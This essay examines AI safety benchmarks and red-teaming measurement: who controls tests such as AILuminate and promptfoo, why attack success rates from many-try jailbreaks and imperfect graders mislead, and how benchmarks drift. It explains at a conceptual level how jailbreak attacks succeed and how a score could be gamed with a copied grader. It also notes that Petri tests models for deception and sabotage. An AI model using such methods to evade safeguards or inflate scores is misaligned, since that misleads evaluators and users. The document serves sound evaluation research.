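Control over a shared benchmark includes the power to accept or refuse proposed changes, choose the grader, and name the releases. The release names largely determine whether readers treat a changed test as the same test. If part of the prompt set is secret, whoever keeps it decides which systems to run it on. Whoever runs the leaderboard decides which results appear there, and whoever owns the trademark can stop others from offering a different test under the same name. Control also includes the power to end the project, if only by ceasing to work on it.

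People who had no part in making a benchmark can have the power to end it. RealToxicityPrompts, a test for toxic language, uses Google's Perspective API, an online service, to grade answers. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) mentions that the service will soon shut down. Researchers will still have the prompts, but they won't be able to grade new answers as earlier papers did.

The table compares five arrangements.

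| Arrangement | Example | Who accepts changes and names releases | Who controls the grader and hidden items | Who could end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One maintainer | Garak in 2023 | Derczynski | Derczynski, with nothing hidden | Derczynski |
| Company | Promptfoo since March 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI, though users can edit their own copies | OpenAI |
| Government institute | The US institute's fork of AgentDojo | Institute staff | Institute staff, who keep the newest attacks private | The institute |
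| Volunteer foundation | OWASP's list of LLM risks | The list's core team | Nobody, since a list of risks has neither | OWASP |
| Industry consortium | AILuminate | MLCommons and its working group | MLCommons | MLCommons |

A single maintainer can act quickly, but the project may stop if that person stops working on it. OWASP has less power than the others because it doesn't score anyone. Its influence comes from its categories, which companies use to sort their own findings. Its volunteers can also be employees of technology companies. Derczynski, for example, belongs to the core team behind OWASP's list and works for NVIDIA.

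### How a consortium runs AILuminate

MLCommons is a non-profit that grew out of a project for comparing the speed of AI systems. Its board includes people from universities and from small and large companies. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version of the MLCommons safety benchmark, which tests how general-purpose chatbots respond to harmful requests. MLCommons developed the benchmark with help from the AI Verify Foundation, another non-profit.

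Anyone could join the working group, which divided the job into eight workstreams with volunteer leads. The group made design decisions, such as which hazards to cover, by consensus, while MLCommons' contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions. Employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA co-wrote the paper, and one of the three chairs works for Google, but deciding by consensus prevents any one company from making the design decisions alone.

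The group settled on 12 categories of hazard:

- Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy.
- Two depend on context: sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law.

A company can leave out a contextual category that doesn't matter for its product. For most crimes, an answer fails if it enables, encourages or endorses the crime, but general information about it is acceptable. For specialised advice, an answer passes if it includes a disclaimer, and graders don't check whether the advice is correct. This rule is easy to apply, but a chatbot could pass with bad medical advice if it told the user to see a doctor.

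MLCommons owns the prompts, which it paid three suppliers to write. The 24,000 prompts are divided into a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. MLCommons publishes 10% of the practice set and provides the rest on request. It keeps the official set confidential so that developers can't tune their models to it, and it holds further prompts in reserve.

Some prompts imitate a user who directly asks for something harmful, and others imitate one who knows a little about safety measures and might, for example, claim to be a safety researcher. None imitates an expert who adapts to the chatbot's replies, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that such an attacker would get many more unsafe answers.

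The grader is a group of LLMs whose verdicts MLCommons combines. MLCommons keeps secret the exact models, their training data and how it combines their verdicts. Otherwise a developer could use the same grader to block every chatbot answer that would fail, and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe product. MLCommons built the grader to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so it also marks many safe answers as unsafe.

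To turn the verdicts into a grade, MLCommons divides the system's share of unsafe answers by that of a reference:

ratio = system's share of unsafe answers / reference's share of unsafe answers

| Grade | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Excellent | At most 0.1% unsafe answers, whatever the ratio |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 |
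| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

MLCommons bases the reference on the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, which others can download and run. It uses the worse of the two scores, so at least two such models always earn Good or better.

Suppose the reference gives unsafe answers to 2% of the official prompts. A chatbot that gives unsafe answers to 1% has half the reference rate and earns Very Good. If better small models then lower the reference rate to 0.5%, the same chatbot has twice the reference rate and earns only Fair. Whoever decides which models qualify for the reference, and when to update it, can therefore change other systems' grades without changing any prompts. The threshold for Excellent stays at 12 unsafe answers in 12,000.

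Comparing a system with a reference also partly offsets the grader's excessive strictness, since the grader is strict with both. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a result's margin of error can span more than one grade, which matters to a buyer who sees only "Good" or "Fair".

### The jailbreak benchmark

One of the studies behind AILuminate showed why it needed a harder companion benchmark. PRISM Eval, a company that tests AI systems, adapted its prompts to the target system and raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Techniques that worked against one system often worked less well against another.

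*AILuminate Security*, by Goel, Parrish and colleagues, introduced version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark. Derczynski, who created garak, is a co-author. The benchmark keeps AILuminate's hazards and grading method but adds text-only attacks and attacks that combine text with an image. Its main new measure is the "Resilience Gap", which MLCommons defines as the difference between a model's safety under normal conditions and its safety under attack.

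All 39 models that MLCommons tested were less safe under attack than without it. Readers need the score under attack as well as the gap between the two scores, because a model with a small gap can still be less safe than one with a larger gap. For example, a chatbot that goes from 30% unsafe answers to 32% has a gap of 2 percentage points, but it is much less safe under attack than one that goes from 1% to 10%, a gap of 9 points.

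MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that no system earned Excellent in the text-only test and three earned Very Good, but it doesn't name the systems. Buyers therefore can't use these results to choose a chatbot, although the developers of weaker systems avoid embarrassment over a test that may still have faults. MLCommons still listed the benchmark as a draft release in June 2026.

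### Tools and hosts that change hands

A consortium's members have to agree before they change a benchmark, whereas a company can gain full control of a tool by buying its owner. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo and would build its security tests into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that use AI agents, and promised to keep developing the open-source version. A week later, Promptfoo had joined OpenAI, according to a dated notice in a copy of its introductory page.

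Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, claimed in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that 130,000 developers used the tool each month. Monthly users are better evidence of adoption than GitHub stars, though the figure comes from people who were selling the company. Promptfoo still has its MIT licence, but OpenAI, whose models developers test with promptfoo, now decides what the official version contains.

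The security company CrowdStrike (2026) announced on 3 November that it had agreed to buy Dreadnode. Dreadnode's software runs more than 100 attack strategies against companies' AI systems and sorts the findings by OWASP's and other categories. Exame's *CrowdStrike mira segurança da IA com compra de startups* (2026) gives the price as about $95 million, citing the Wall Street Journal. According to *CrowdStrike Aktie*, a report on CrowdStrike's third-quarter results, the purchase had not yet closed but was due to close the following quarter.

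NVIDIA's planned purchase of Hugging Face is a far larger deal, and it mainly involves a platform that hosts tests rather than a test itself. International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face* reports that the companies signed their agreement on 2 September 2026 and that Hugging Face hosts about 500,000 datasets. NVIDIA expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. By late October the US Department of Justice was asking whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such questions are routine in large mergers and don't show that NVIDIA has done anything wrong.

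A host can remove a dataset, restrict access to it or change how easily people find it, but people would notice if it rewrote someone else's benchmark and passed it off as the original. Control over what people find may matter most for test sets, since researchers such as Alvarado Garcia and colleagues search Hugging Face for them. NVIDIA has committed to let users keep uploading and downloading the datasets of their choice. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) describes doubts that are mostly about chips, with critics suspecting that NVIDIA could make models on the site run fastest on its own hardware.

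In October 2025, Anthropic launched Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, tests a target model in simulated situations. Another model then grades the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI, so that people across the industry will see Petri's results as "neutral and credible". Anthropic didn't announce who would pay for the work. It can still choose how to run Petri on its own models and which results to publish, so the transfer gives the tool more independence than it gives the scores in Anthropic's reports.

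### Should a tested company own the test?

Anthropic's reason for giving Petri away implies a general argument against companies owning tests of their own products:

1. The owner of a test can change its scores by choosing the items, the grader and the timing of releases.
2. A company benefits when its own products score well.
3. People who read the scores often can't check the choices behind them.
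4. Readers therefore can't tell whether a company made those choices honestly, and have less reason to trust its test than one with an independent owner.

If a shared reference needs that trust, a tested company shouldn't own one.

Whoever chooses a benchmark's questions can change how models rank, even without cheating. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, imagine two models that can each solve half of all tasks. On a test made up only of tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, they would score 100% and 0%. They see a milder form of this problem in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Its organisers kept only questions that a few chosen models had failed, which put those models at a disadvantage against any newcomer.

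The second premise holds, but companies have other interests too, and whether they prefer high or low scores depends on what they sell. A developer wants to find weaknesses before its customers do, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Instant's score dropped on a test the company had adapted. CrowdStrike sells protection for AI systems and plans to use Dreadnode's findings to recommend protective policies, so a test that overstates weaknesses could be good for its business.

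The third premise holds better for some tools than for others. Anyone can read promptfoo's code and see what OpenAI has changed. By contrast, Branford and Kraft point to FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark made by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for it, and the two organisations kept this quiet until OpenAI had announced its o3 model with a record score on the benchmark. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but readers should have been told about the funding when they saw the score.

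FrontierMath also shows that a company doesn't have to own a benchmark to influence it. A company can even skew its own results without any influence over the benchmark. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as admitting that Meta's team "fudged" Llama 4's results "a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. An independent owner could not have prevented this unless it also ran the tests.

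One good argument for company ownership is that someone has to pay for maintenance. The maintainers of Inspect Evals couldn't keep up with submissions, and a company's paid staff could ease that problem. AILuminate also had to pay its prompt suppliers and two companies that labelled answers. But a company can pay for a test without controlling every part of it. It could employ the people who maintain the code while an outside body kept the hidden items and published the results.

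They can also reply that anyone who distrusts a result can rerun the test. Rerunning it is a good check against false reports if the prompts, the grader and the same version of the model are available, but a poor one against a biased choice of items. In Wohnig and colleagues' example, an honest outsider who repeated the test would get 100% and 0% again.

Users can also fork an open-source project if its owner abuses it. An open licence prevents OpenAI from taking back existing copies of promptfoo and lets others continue from the last version they trust. The possibility of a fork gives an owner a reason to behave well. Forks don't have to be hostile, as the US institute's repairs to AgentDojo showed.

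### What a fork cannot copy

A fork usually has to take a new name. The Apache licence that garak uses, for example, lets people change and redistribute the code but not use its owner's trademarks. If a company's computers are set up to install "promptfoo" automatically, they will keep fetching the official version after a fork appears, until somebody notices the dispute, decides that the fork is better and changes the instructions.

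Hidden items are even harder to replace. MLCommons has published ModelBench, the software that runs AILuminate, and a critic could copy it along with the 1,200 public prompts, which are 5% of the 24,000. Without the official prompts or the grader, she could build a similar test but not check a grade that MLCommons had awarded. AILuminate is therefore the hardest benchmark in the table to fork, even though its design process was the most widely shared.

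People who fork a benchmark also can't make its users switch. This is a bigger problem for a benchmark than for most software. A garak probe finds the same weakness however many people run it, but a benchmark score is useful because other people have scores to compare it with. If half the users move to a fork with a different grader, both groups lose some of those comparisons. Users may therefore stay with a benchmark whose owner they distrust, for the same reason researchers keep using prompts they dislike.

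The independence argument is strongest for tests with secret items, because outsiders cannot fork or rerun them. Wohnig and colleagues warn that private benchmarks shift authority to whoever maintains them. They propose PeerBench, a system in which many contributors write and review the questions. Each contributor would publish a digital fingerprint of the questions and answers before the test, so nobody could secretly change them later. Models would take the test in a sealed environment, and the organisers would retire some questions after each round so others could inspect them.

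MLCommons could do part of this without changing its benchmark much by publishing its old prompts, which it owns and has reserved the right to publish. Outsiders could then look for duplicates, ambiguous requests and mistaken verdicts. PeerBench is only a prototype, and its contributors could collude, though its designers hope to discourage this with reputation scores and penalties.

### Whose definition of harm

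Branford and Kraft argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that an independent owner can still impose a narrow idea of harm on everyone else. They draw on two of the forms of oppression that the political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished. In *cultural imperialism*, a dominant group treats its own experience as the norm, so other people's views look like exceptions. In *powerlessness*, people take part in an activity without any say over its terms.

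Branford and Kraft think benchmarks can produce both. A small group decides what counts as a toxic or unsafe answer, and developers train their models to score well by that definition. Researchers who disagree can publish another benchmark, but they may still have to report results on the famous one before anyone pays attention. The companies that build the systems also have a large say in how to evaluate them, and they benefit when people use the systems.

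They call this an *avoidable structural injustice*. It is structural because it can result from many reasonable decisions by people who mean no harm, such as reusing a dataset to compare results. It is avoidable because the largest companies have the power to change the system and haven't used it. They also identify *exploitation*, in which researchers' benchmark work mainly benefits rich companies, and *marginalisation*, in which people who lack enough computing power or work on less common languages are left at the edge of the field.

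The evidence for the general pattern is reasonable, but little of it comes from red teaming. Branford and Kraft cite a study of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. Their best example for safety tests is Perspective API, whose definition of toxicity many researchers adopted despite its known biases. But the spread of a definition isn't enough to support the charge of injustice, since a definition can spread simply because most people find it acceptable. Few people would object, for example, to AILuminate's rule against helping someone build a nerve-gas weapon.

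The objection is much stronger for hate, defamation and sexual content, where laws and customs differ between countries. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a multilingual team wrote AILuminate's rules in American English and in line with US cultural norms. They also concede that there was no public comment period, whereas NIST held one for its draft guidance. Companies can leave out sexual content, but hate and defamation are part of AILuminate's minimum for every region.

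Branford and Kraft want regulators to support repeated local evaluations in which the people affected can challenge the criteria. They accept that science needs some shared standards. But if a Kenyan test and a French test defined hate differently, nobody could compare their scores directly, and comparison is one of the main reasons for having a benchmark. A possible compromise is for countries to share rules on weapons and child abuse and set their own on hate and defamation. A buyer would then get one score comparable across countries and another that applied only to her own.

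MLCommons has taken a small step towards local input. It chose Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers to produce 1,000 prompts for each category, partly because the main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Indian culture. This should make the prompts more realistic, but MLCommons set the categories. One of the AILuminate paper's many authors works for Tattle, so the organisation may have had some say in those too.

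## When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack success rates (ASRs) are often not enough to conclude that one system is safer than another, or that one attack works better than another. A buyer who sees an ASR of 40% for one chatbot and 65% for another may therefore be wrong to conclude that the first is safer.

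In a medical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment might survive for three years, compared with 40% on the usual one. These rates describe what happened to the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know about future patients, so they use the rates as estimates for a larger population. An attack success rate (ASR) is also an estimate, because a tester who has results for 100 requests usually wants to know how the chatbot handles harmful requests in general.

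### What an ASR estimates

In this account, three things define the quantity that an ASR estimates:

- the *success criteria*, which determine which answers count as harmful
- the *distribution of goals*, meaning the kinds of harmful request that matter and how common each kind is
- the *conditions*, such as what the attacker knows and how many tries he gets

The tester can't observe this quantity directly. Her prompt set is a sample of the goals, and her grader is a stand-in for the success criteria.

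Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* means that comparing the two quantities would make sense even if the tester knew them exactly. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another fails this condition, however many patients take part. *Measurement validity* means that each ASR accurately measures its own quantity. A trial would fail this condition if one hospital recorded deaths less carefully than the other.

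A definition of harm has to be relevant to safety as well as precise. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who counts an answer as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any grader could apply that rule perfectly, but the resulting ASR wouldn't measure safety.

### One try against 392

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues developed an attack called Generation Exploitation, which changes not the request but the settings that control how a model picks its words. On a Llama 2 model, they reported ASRs of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for the GCG attack.

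For each request, they collected eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the grader judged it. GCG improved the text it added to each request over 500 steps, but the target answered the final version only once.

If a request has a 1% chance of working on each independent try, the chance that it fails 392 times in a row is 0.99³⁹², or about 2%. At least one try therefore works about 98% of the time, although a single try would work only 1% of the time. So 0.89 estimates how often at least one of 392 tries works, and 0.31 estimates how often one try works. (The scoring model doesn't always pick the right answer, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that this lowered the ASR only modestly.)

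None of this shows that GCG is the better attack. To find out, someone could also grade 392 of the 500 versions GCG produced during its run.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated Huang's experiment with 49 answers at every setting. On the same model, the one-try ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest *temperatures*, where the model chooses words more randomly. But the share of requests that worked at least once rose steadily with temperature. This can happen because a higher temperature spreads the successes over more requests. If two requests out of ten always work and the other eight never do, the average success rate is 20% per try, and only two requests work even after 49 tries. If each of the ten has a 20% chance per try, the average is the same, but all ten will almost certainly work at least once in 49 tries.

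Extra tries can also make an elaborate attack look more effective than it is. Junjie Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries per request, but gave the plain requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, and 83% worked at least once. The best of the 17 methods scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two teams used different graders, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. The rerun also used a temperature of 2.0, twice the highest in Huang's original experiment. Still, the result is a good reason to ask anyone who presents a many-try attack to show that it beats repeating the plain request.

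The right number of tries depends on the attacker. An evaluation should allow one try if it is about ordinary users who ask for something harmful once, and hundreds if it is about a determined attacker. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, add that some tries take more effort than others. Many simple attempts may take an attacker less effort than one carefully optimised prompt, but a provider can more easily notice hundreds of nearly identical requests. They recommend holding either the effort or the success rate constant when comparing two attacks.

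Readers can't rely on the names of these counting rules, because researchers have published figures for at least two of them as "Top-1". Suppose one invented story gets a chatbot to comply with half of the requests, and a second story works on the other half. Under one "Top-1" rule, a request counts as broken if either story works, so the ASR is 100%. Under another, the tester reports the success rate of the single best story, which is 50%.

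### Requests that aren't harmful

Chu and colleagues meant each of their 160 requests to violate a rule that major AI companies set for their users. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that were plainly allowed. Several of the ten were questions about whether the model could do something forbidden, rather than instructions to do it. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban.

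The 83% from plain repetition has the same weakness, since it comes from the same 160 requests. It is useful for comparing repetition with the jailbreaks, which were tested on those requests too, but it's a poor measure of how unsafe Llama 2 is.

Comparing kinds of harm is even harder to defend. If a model has a higher ASR for adult content than for hate, the adult-content prompts may simply have been easier. The comparison would make sense if both sets of prompts reflected what real users ask, because the tester could then say which kind of harm occurs more often in practice.

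The definition of success can matter as much as the requests. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) scored the same small set of attacks on six models in two ways. ASRs were 97.6% to 100% when partly usable answers counted as successes, and 66.7% to 78.6% when an answer had to be complete.

### How grader errors change the score

Even when two testers use the same requests, number of tries and definition of harm, comparing their attack success rates can be misleading if the grader makes different mistakes on the two systems.

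Let *a* be the true success rate, the share of answers that really meet the success criteria. The grader's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of these successes that it catches. Its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The true successes add TPR × a to the score. The failures make up the remaining 1 − a of the answers and add FPR × (1 − a). With one answer per request, this gives:

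expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case with two equally vulnerable systems. Attacks on each succeed half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet the expected ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. With 100 answers from each system, the counts look like this:

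| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True successes | 50 | 50 |
| True successes that the grader catches | 38 | 45 |
| Failures that it wrongly counts | 8 | 15 |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |

A reader would think that System B was much easier to attack. Knowing that the grader was 80% accurate on both systems wouldn't help, because accuracy combines the two kinds of mistake.

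If the grader had the same TPR and the same FPR on both systems, the measured difference in ASR would be the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, a true gap of 20 percentage points would shrink to 12, but the systems would stay in the right order. An imperfect grader can therefore still rank systems if its error rates are the same on all of them. If the TPR equals the FPR, however, the grader does no better than chance, and the expected ASR is the same whatever the target does.

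A tester who knows both error rates can undo the distortion by rearranging the formula:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For System A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for System B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5. But she needs separate error rates for each system, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreaking studies rarely report them.

False positives matter most when true successes are rare. An AILuminate grade, for example, compares a chatbot's share of unsafe answers with a reference's. Suppose the true share is 1% for both and the grader catches every unsafe answer, but it also flags 1% of the reference's safe answers and 3% of the chatbot's. The measured shares are then about 2% for the reference and 4% for the chatbot, so the chatbot is graded Fair instead of Good. Using a reference corrects for false positives only if the grader flags safe answers from both at about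 the same rate.

Grading errors also add up over repeated tries, as Beyer and colleagues warn. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer still has a 98% chance of at least one flag in 392 tries. A grader probably makes the same mistake on similar answers, which would lower that figure, but wrong flags will still tend to inflate the success rates of many-try attacks more than those of one-try attacks.

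### How accurate the graders are

The size of this problem depends on how much real graders' error rates vary. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four common graders on 100 answers that people had already labelled, half of them as harmful. They then had a model rewrite the answers in other styles. A person's labels for the new versions matched the original labels almost perfectly, so the rewriting had barely changed which answers were harmful.

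When the answers were turned into stories, HarmBench's grader missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones, down from 22%. By the formula, its ASR on this set would fall from 55% to 39%. The ASR from LLaMA Guard, a grader from Meta, would instead rise from 54% to 58%. A model that often answers in stories could therefore look safer or less safe than other models, depending on the grader. The sample is small, and the 24-point rise in missed harmful answers comes from just 12 answers. Eiras and colleagues also found that deliberate changes to the answers could make one of the four graders miss every harmful one.

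The wording of a grader's instructions can change the result. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected answers from six models to 400 HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them with 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. DeepSeek V3 had the highest share under every version, but models in the middle of the ranking changed places. GLM-5 had a higher share than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one version (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower share under another (15.0% against 16.8%).

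Most of this instability came from copyright, where the harmful share varied by 39.6 percentage points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. The practitioner who dropped HarmBench's copyright prompts had therefore removed its least stable part. Zhang had no human labels, so these results show how much the 12 versions disagree but not which is right.

A much larger comparison by Beyer and colleagues also lacks human labels. They ran ten attacks on 25 models and graded nearly 5.3 million answers with both HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's graders. StrongREJECT's grader gave lower ASRs, as expected from its stricter definition of success. The gap varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, so the choice of grader can change which model or attack ranks higher.

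Beyer and colleagues also found a case in which human labels changed a published comparison. OpenAI researchers had compared o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts. The automated grader marked about 87.5% of o1's answers and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, according to figures Beyer and colleagues estimated from a chart. That gap is too large to attribute to chance. Human graders put the figures at 92% and 90%, a difference chance could easily explain. The automated grader had marked too many of both models' answers as unsafe, and its error was much larger for Claude. This doesn't prove that the two models were equally safe. Because both models answered the same prompts, a paired statistical test could have detected a smaller difference than the test Beyer and colleagues used. OpenAI's researchers also had larger internal datasets that supported their main conclusion.

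*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results. It compares four graders with human labels on answers to five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders were right only slightly more than half the time. Their accuracy also varied with the combination of attack and target. Using several graders did not solve this, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

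These figures probably exaggerate how bad graders are in ordinary use. The researchers had people label 6,642 answers, all of which StrongREJECT's small grader had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which are the easiest answers to grade and make up the majority of a typical test.

An ASR is calculated from the answers a grader flags as harmful, so mistakes among them matter. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects each ASR by multiplying it by the grader's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. If a grader counts 90 successes and its precision is 30%, the corrected figure is 27. In one comparison, the correction moved Best-of-N, an attack that can make up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts, from the highest ASR to the lowest. The correction removes false successes but doesn't add successes the grader missed. Its size is also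 uncertain, because the paper counts 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones but reverses the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless.

### What a common benchmark repairs

A common benchmark can fix most problems of conceptual coherence. If everyone uses the same requests, number of tries and counting rule, nobody will accidentally compare a success rate based on one try with one based on 392. Shared software also removes differences that papers seldom mention. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one Llama model with several set-ups that a researcher might reasonably choose, and the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%.

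Common reporting rules would also help with chance variation. If 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%, but few papers report this interval. A benchmark could require it, or include enough requests to narrow it. More requests would not correct a grader that treats two systems differently, though.

A common benchmark also doesn't settle disputes over what counts as harm, such as those about hate or song lyrics. Sharing a grader doesn't remove its uneven errors either. For example, HarmBench fixes the answer length, which makes tests more uniform, but Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that length affects the score mainly because graders make different mistakes on long and short answers.

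They point out that the results of two different tests can also be compared if the tests measure the same thing about equally well. A company that wants to compare toxic speech in English and French needs one definition of toxicity, but it has to use different prompts and perhaps different graders. The same reasoning would apply to Tattle's Hindi prompts for AILuminate.

The most direct remedy for uneven grader errors is to have people check a sample of answers for every new attack, defence or model. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100, which takes little work and would expose a grader that fails badly, but is too few to detect smaller differences. If half of the 100 answers are harmless, the false positive rate in the example above has a margin of error of at least 10 percentage points, so the check would often miss the difference between System A's 16% and System B's 30%.

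Beyer and colleagues also give reasons not to demand too much of these tests. Larger tests cost more, which would shut out university groups with little computing power, and a small test is enough when the effect is large. Research on image generation advanced quickly even though its usual metrics disagreed with human judgement. Zhang's results also suggest that large differences can persist when the grader's instructions change, since DeepSeek V3 came last every time. A buyer can reasonably give some weight to a gap of 30 percentage points between two systems tested in the same way, but a gap of five points is very weak evidence unless someone has checked the grader on both systems.

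### Red teaming without a rate

Many red teamers could say they don't need an ASR. If a tester gets a bank's chatbot to reveal one customer's account details, the bank has a problem to fix, whether the attack worked on the first try or the 392nd. The tester can read that answer herself, so an automated grader's average accuracy doesn't matter. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and limit their argument to red teaming that produces rates for comparison. Like these red teamers, Garak's maintainers put discovery ahead of benchmarking.

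The reply works as long as the tester claims only that the weakness exists. If the bank repairs the chatbot and then says it is harder to attack than before, or safer than a competitor's, the bank is comparing success rates, even if it publishes no numbers. Neither one successful attack nor a week without another is enough to support that claim.

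## How a benchmark's score changes meaning

The bank could support its claim by running the same benchmark before and after the repair, but the comparison would fail if the benchmark had changed in between. *Benchmark drift* is a change in what a benchmark's score means while its name stays the same. A reader who sees only the name and the score can easily mistake this drift for a change in the target.

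A score is an estimate, as Chouldechova and colleagues argue, so its meaning may change if the benchmark starts to estimate something else, for example when new requests cover a different mix of harms. Its meaning may also change if the benchmark still estimates the same thing but with different errors, for example when someone replaces the grader.

*The Moving Target* (2026) uses "drift" in a different sense, for changes in trustworthiness benchmark scores from one generation of an open-source chat model to the next. Across 40 such steps, scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points, and nearly half of the changes were declines. This isn't benchmark drift, because the models changed and the tests didn't. But the changes were large enough that a change of test that moves a score by six or eight points can look like the effect of a new model generation.

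Benchmark drift has five main sources, and a tester needs a different check for each.

| What changes | How to detect it |
| --- | --- |
| Items: someone edits, adds or removes requests | Compare the two lists, and score the items they share separately |
| Grader: someone replaces or updates it | Give the old and new graders the same stored answers |
| Harness or default settings | Run the same model on the same items in both set-ups, and compare the exact text that each one sends |
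| Reference models | Look at the target's own pass rate, and recalculate its relative score with the old reference models |
| Purpose: people use the score for something new | Compare what they claim with what the test's makers designed it to show |

### Edited items

The tester whose longer list made an unchanged chatbot look worse could have avoided the mistake by scoring her original 100 requests separately. This check also works when someone removes items, as the participant who dropped HarmBench's copyright prompts did, but only if researchers publish each item's result as well as the average.

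Small edits to the wording are harder to notice because the old and new lists of problems look almost the same. *The Wording Effect* (2026) presents BenchDrift, a program that rewords benchmark problems, checks that each new version still has the same correct answer, and tests whether the model's result changes, which the paper calls "drift". Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems. If it fails at least one rewording of 12 of those 70, and solves at least one rewording of 8 of the other 30, its score of 70% could have been anywhere from 58% to 78%, depending on the wording.

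A single edited version of the benchmark would probably move the score much less, because the two ends of the range come from taking the worst or the best wording of every problem. The method also requires problems with a known correct answer. In a jailbreak test, a new wording may be a new attack. For example, one wrong detail in the wording of an AgentDojo attack roughly halved its success rate. A maintainer who edits the wording of a prompt set should therefore give it a new version number, even if every request still means the same thing.

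### A new grader

Suppose a tester has stored a chatbot's answers to 1,000 attacks, and 200 of the answers are harmful, so the true attack success rate is 20%. In January she grades the answers with a grader that has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.90 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.05. In June she regrades the same answers with its replacement, which has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.15.

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
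| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers it catches, out of 200 | 180 | 160 |
| Harmless answers it wrongly flags, out of 800 | 40 | 120 |
| All the answers it flags | 220 | 280 |
| Reported attack success rate (ASR) | 22% | 28% |

The reported rate rises from 22% to 28%, although the chatbot hasn't changed. An ordinary confidence interval wouldn't reveal the problem, because it accounts only for chance. With 1,000 answers, the 95% intervals are 19.4% to 24.6% and 25.2% to 30.8%, so the difference looks real. According to garak's *Reporting*, the software's own intervals can account for a detector's error rates, but they assume the detector is perfect if nobody has measured those rates.

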